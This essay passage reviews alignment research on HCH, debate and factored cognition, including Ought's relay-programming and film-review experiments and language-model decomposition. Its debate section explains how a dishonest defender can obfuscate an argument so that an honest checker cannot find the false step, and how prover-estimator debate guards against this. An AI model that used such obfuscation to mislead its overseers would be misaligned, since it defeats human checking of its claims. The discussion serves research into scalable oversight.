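Harth thought that nearly all of his objections to HCH didn't apply to debate, since the debaters start with good subquestions and the judge doesn't have to find any. The judge can't learn many new skills during a debate, but Harth thought that following an argument takes only a limited set. Formal proof systems support this view because they reduce every proof to a few kinds of step.

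He illustrates this with the nilpotent operator from his three sample problems. T is a linear operator on seven-dimensional real space, I is the operator that changes nothing, and the task is to prove that no power of T² + T + I is zero. A defender could give this explanation:

1. There is a nonzero vector v that T simply multiplies by some real number λ.
2. There is a positive number α such that T² + T + I multiplies v by α.
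3. These two facts imply that no power of T² + T + I is zero.

The judge needs to know that α is (λ + ½)² + ¾ only if the attacker disputes statement 2. If the attacker disputes statement 3, the judge only needs to know that α is positive, because repeatedly multiplying v by a positive number never gives zero. Harth prefers this to a version that lists every line of algebra at the same level, because it hides more complexity. It is a good example of the principle, which the defender can use because they already have the proof and so know where to hide α.

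Harth gave debate about an 80% chance of not failing for fundamental reasons. He warned that this figure made debate look too promising, because practical problems might end the attempt before any fundamental one showed up. He gave ideal debate roughly a 60% chance of working out.

Harth was already worried about a practical problem, obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano had described in 2020. A dishonest defender can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the honest attacker can't find the false one, even when both agents know that there is one. If the argument has 100 steps and the attacker has to guess, it finds the flaw 1% of the time. Harth's theorem doesn't cover this case because its agents can search through everything. A real attacker, much like Hannah, may not understand the problem well enough to know where to look.

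The doubly-efficient debate of 2023 avoids the trap, but requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step format and changes the attacker's task. One agent, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true, instead of looking for the flaw. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither agent can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

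Suppose the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. A dishonest prover who doesn't know which step is false can't reliably show that any of these figures is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation, even if the prover obfuscates.

This protection also makes it harder for an honest prover to win. If all 100 steps are true and the answer depends on every one of them, an estimate of 99% for each step is only one percentage point too low, so the prover gains little by correcting it. But if the doubts are independent, they leave a 37% chance that all the steps hold. The prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its subclaims shift slightly. The first version of the paper defined stability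 wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect, and a July 2026 revision corrects the error. The prover needs only one stable way to divide the problem, but some true answers may have none that anyone can find efficiently. The protocol then rejects the true answer, because it provides no way to distinguish a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated false one.

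## What experiments with people and language models show

In 2018 Ought began testing whether people can solve problems in small pieces. Its experiments, and a larger programming study by other researchers, differ in who divided the work and in how much information passed between the parts. Both matter because Harth recommends divisions with short results and doubts that people can find such divisions for problems they don't yet understand.

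### Relay programming

The first experiment, relay programming, was the idea of Buck Shlegeris, who had been reading Christiano's posts on amplification. Each player works on a problem for ten minutes and then hands it to a newcomer. Shlegeris expected this to suit some tasks better than others. He thought building a simple web interface might take less than twice as long as usual, because the next step is normally obvious. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself, working in ten-minute turns, could translate a complicated English sentence into good French.

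Ben Goldhaber ran the experiment for Ought from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles that checks answers automatically. Most would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. Players shared a document for notes and a code editor, and had to figure out for themselves how to divide the work. In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

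That is a poor result, but the players had little time for each problem. Slightly earlier, Ought had counted 281 turns on the 40 problems, an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. Some puzzles would have taken one person longer than that. Many chains therefore stopped too early to show how much slower a relay is than one person.

The longest chain, of 41 players, failed because of a one-line bug that nobody could find in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer wrong by only 10⁻⁸. Players solved one puzzle by quickly building on each other's work.

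A participant later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read it. They made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the participant could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. This is a good subproblem in Harth's sense, since the other players need to know only that the test takes a number and returns yes or no. Finding a bug is much harder to separate from the rest of the work, because it often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

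Relay players could pass on everything they had written, as in the chain of HCH nodes with full notes, but the notes could grow so long that reading them took the whole turn.

At about the same time, Ought tried a tree of questions, using its program Mosaic. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one question in the tree, usually for 90 seconds, and could create subquestions for others to answer. The groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes, so they finished only a few.

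The time limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limits on message length, for instance 400 characters in and out of each workspace. This keeps the interface short but gives people time to think. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that its experiments had probably not reached the hardest part. Ought's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, acknowledged that the early participants knew the research background, and thought larger experiments were necessary.

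### The dispute over the relay

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay had failed in the way anyone familiar with real companies would expect. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth described his post as an uncharitable statement of his intuitions, harsher than his considered view.

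Goldhaber drew a weaker conclusion. The groups had found the puzzles hard, but he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Ought also found that players needed several attempts to learn how to prepare the next person's turn, and that some couldn't have solved such puzzles even alone. Wentworth's story also fits the explanation that the players were the cause, because if one player could solve in a single turn what others couldn't solve at all, the outcome depended heavily on who was playing.

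Wentworth argues mostly from examples of ordinary work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He accepts that many problems divide well, including making anything that is made on a production line. But a plan to align AI by dividing problems requires people to divide every subproblem that comes up, and a single one they can't divide could make the plan fail.

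One commenter supported him with an example that counts against short interfaces. In the commenter's experience, a team of ten can design a better product than any one member, but only if they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by finding out that the customer needs something slightly different. An interface that hides the laser from the programmer also hides the easiest solution. Harth's software example doesn't cover this case, because its three parts have few connections and the interfaces are already right.

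Others thought that companies were a poor guide to HCH. Wei Dai pointed out that economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also thought that people in a very large tree would pass on the messages that persuade them, so the answers that reach the top may be the most persuasive rather than the most accurate, even if everyone is honest.

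Rohin Shah had predicted the relay's difficulties. He expected it to take more than 50 times as long as he would alone on one hard puzzle, though he was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, so the poor result didn't change his view of amplification. He argued that a company has to train every employee in its procedures, whereas a tree that reuses one model has to work out a good procedure only once. Wentworth accepted this point but said that if so much depends on the procedure, testing procedures on people should be a high priority.

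### When somebody else divides the work

In the relay, newcomers had to divide the work themselves. Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, tested what newcomers can do when somebody has already divided it. They asked 28 developers to program part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone with their usual tools, and the other half worked in two crowds of seven on tasks with a 15-minute limit. In each task, a developer saw one function with its description, current code and tests, and either added one behaviour to it or reviewed somebody else's change.

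A hidden set of tests checked for 39 behaviours. Developers working alone completed 5.3 on average, and the crowds completed 29.5. Seven people should get more done than one, so it is more informative to measure how much dividing the work reduced each person's output. Seven developers working alone at the average rate would have completed 37 behaviours if they never duplicated each other's work. The crowds completed about 80% of that number. Reviewers who didn't know which group had written the code found no significant difference in quality.

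The crowd and the developers working alone both stored data through a small set of ready-made functions. The crowd saw only how to call them, while the developers could also read the code behind them. The developers spent time studying the underlying database even though they could have just used the functions. This illustrates Harth's idea, because hiding the code spared the crowd from learning something they didn't need.

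Besides short interfaces, the crowds had a ready-made programming environment, reviews and a public scoreboard. They rewrote much of their code, and only 54% of what they first submitted remained at the end. Their program was also routine, whereas Project Euler puzzles need mathematical insight, so comparing the crowds with the relay can't isolate the effect of the division.

Most importantly, the experimenters had chosen the functions and written their descriptions in advance, and Aghayi and LaToza did not measure how long this took. They mention an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing work for a crowd of six, who then needed four weeks to build the program. That is four person-weeks of preparation for at most 24 person-weeks of crowd work, and the preparation included designing the program, which any method requires. So for ordinary software,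 somebody who understands the problem can prepare short interfaces in a reasonable amount of time. The study doesn't test whether the crowd could have come up with the interfaces itself.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

By October 2019, Ought had stopped asking participants to divide and solve tasks and was instead asking them to evaluate experts' work piece by piece, which is closer to debate than to amplification.

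Ought's main test, published in January 2020, used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim, whether true or false, with quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes against it. In the larger version, called depth 2, there were subclaims between the main claim and the quotes. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

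At depth 0, judges saw only the claim, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. The table gives the results with the best settings Ought found for each depth. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: claim alone | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
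| Depth 1: claim and quotes | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Depth 2: with subclaims | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

Judges who had never seen a review could therefore detect some false claims about it. But there were only 49 complete arguments, and rejecting all of them would have been right 51% of the time. Depth 2 got just one more argument right than depth 1, so the test doesn't show that longer arguments help. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data, and two other settings lowered the accuracy at depth 2 to 59% and 55%. Different people gave very different estimates for the same step.

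Requiring every step to pass partly explains the low recall. Depth-2 arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If each step has an independent 90% chance of passing, a true four-step argument passes only 66% of the time.

The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim that was accepted said that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who had read the full review could tell, since one activist was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character quote. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One reviewer spent a paragraph describing a film's scenes in clearly favourable terms, but no single sentence conveyed much praise.

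These experts had the bird's-eye view that Harth's principle assumes. They knew what was relevant but couldn't always make it short, at least in the reviewer's own words. Ought proposed letting the second expert explain an objection as well as quote. An explanation such as "The activists are adults" is four words long and would hide the whole review from the judge. But a judge who hasn't read the review can't tell whether that sentence is true, so a short result can make one judge's work easier while leaving someone else to check it. The experts already knew the answers, so the test measured only how well other people could check those answers.

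### Harth's prediction and the move to language models

As far as the published record shows, Harth's 85% prediction about the hardest textbook exercise came true because Ought never ran such a test, so the outcome is very weak evidence for Harth's view of HCH. The last experiment with people on Ought's own list of the project's results is the one on film reviews, which came out before Harth's sequence. Evans (2020) had announced it on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked there whether this was the final update, since the results seemed inconclusive and he could find nothing newer.

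Ought had meanwhile begun to study whether language models could divide problems. In 2019 it reported 30% accuracy on a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer from material on the web. Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that works on open language models, ran an early, simpler test in which GPT-3 evaluated arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. The brackets already show how to divide such a problem, so the model didn't have to work that out. With one level of nesting, it got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17% and 2%.

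Working in steps made the model more capable, but one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong. Mistakes and badly formed output, such as unbalanced brackets, became more common with deeper nesting. This suggests that the individual steps were also getting harder. Dividing a problem into steps helps less if the amount the model has to read and write at each step grows with the problem.

In September 2022 Ought released a programming library and a tutorial for building such step-by-step processes out of language models. It used the same approach in a research assistant, which had about 1,500 users a month according to *Elicit*. Ought planned for the assistant to help researchers evaluate papers by breaking down questions like "What are the assumptions behind this experimental result?"

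Stuhlmüller wanted the steps to be visible so that people could check them. If a program checks whether a medical trial used a placebo, a person can open each step and see the text the model was given and the answer it produced. Keeping the wider context out of each step also gives some assurance that the written reasoning produced the conclusion, since a step can use only the material passed to it. That benefit would remain even if one model reading the whole paper were just as accurate.

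A program can lose information when it divides some questions this way. Stuhlmüller suggested studying how caffeine affects lifespan by finding something in between, such as an enzyme, then asking how caffeine affects the enzyme and how the enzyme affects lifespan. The two short answers are easy to combine, but he warned that this reasoning goes wrong if it ignores confounders, which are other factors that influence both things being compared. If people with high levels of the enzyme also tend to smoke, the enzyme's apparent effect on lifespan may be due to smoking, and nobody could tell from a short answer that leaves out how the researchers measured the effect. The individual answers weren't fully reliable either. Stuhlmüller reported that Ought had reduced its models' misrepresentations to about 10%, which he called unacceptable.
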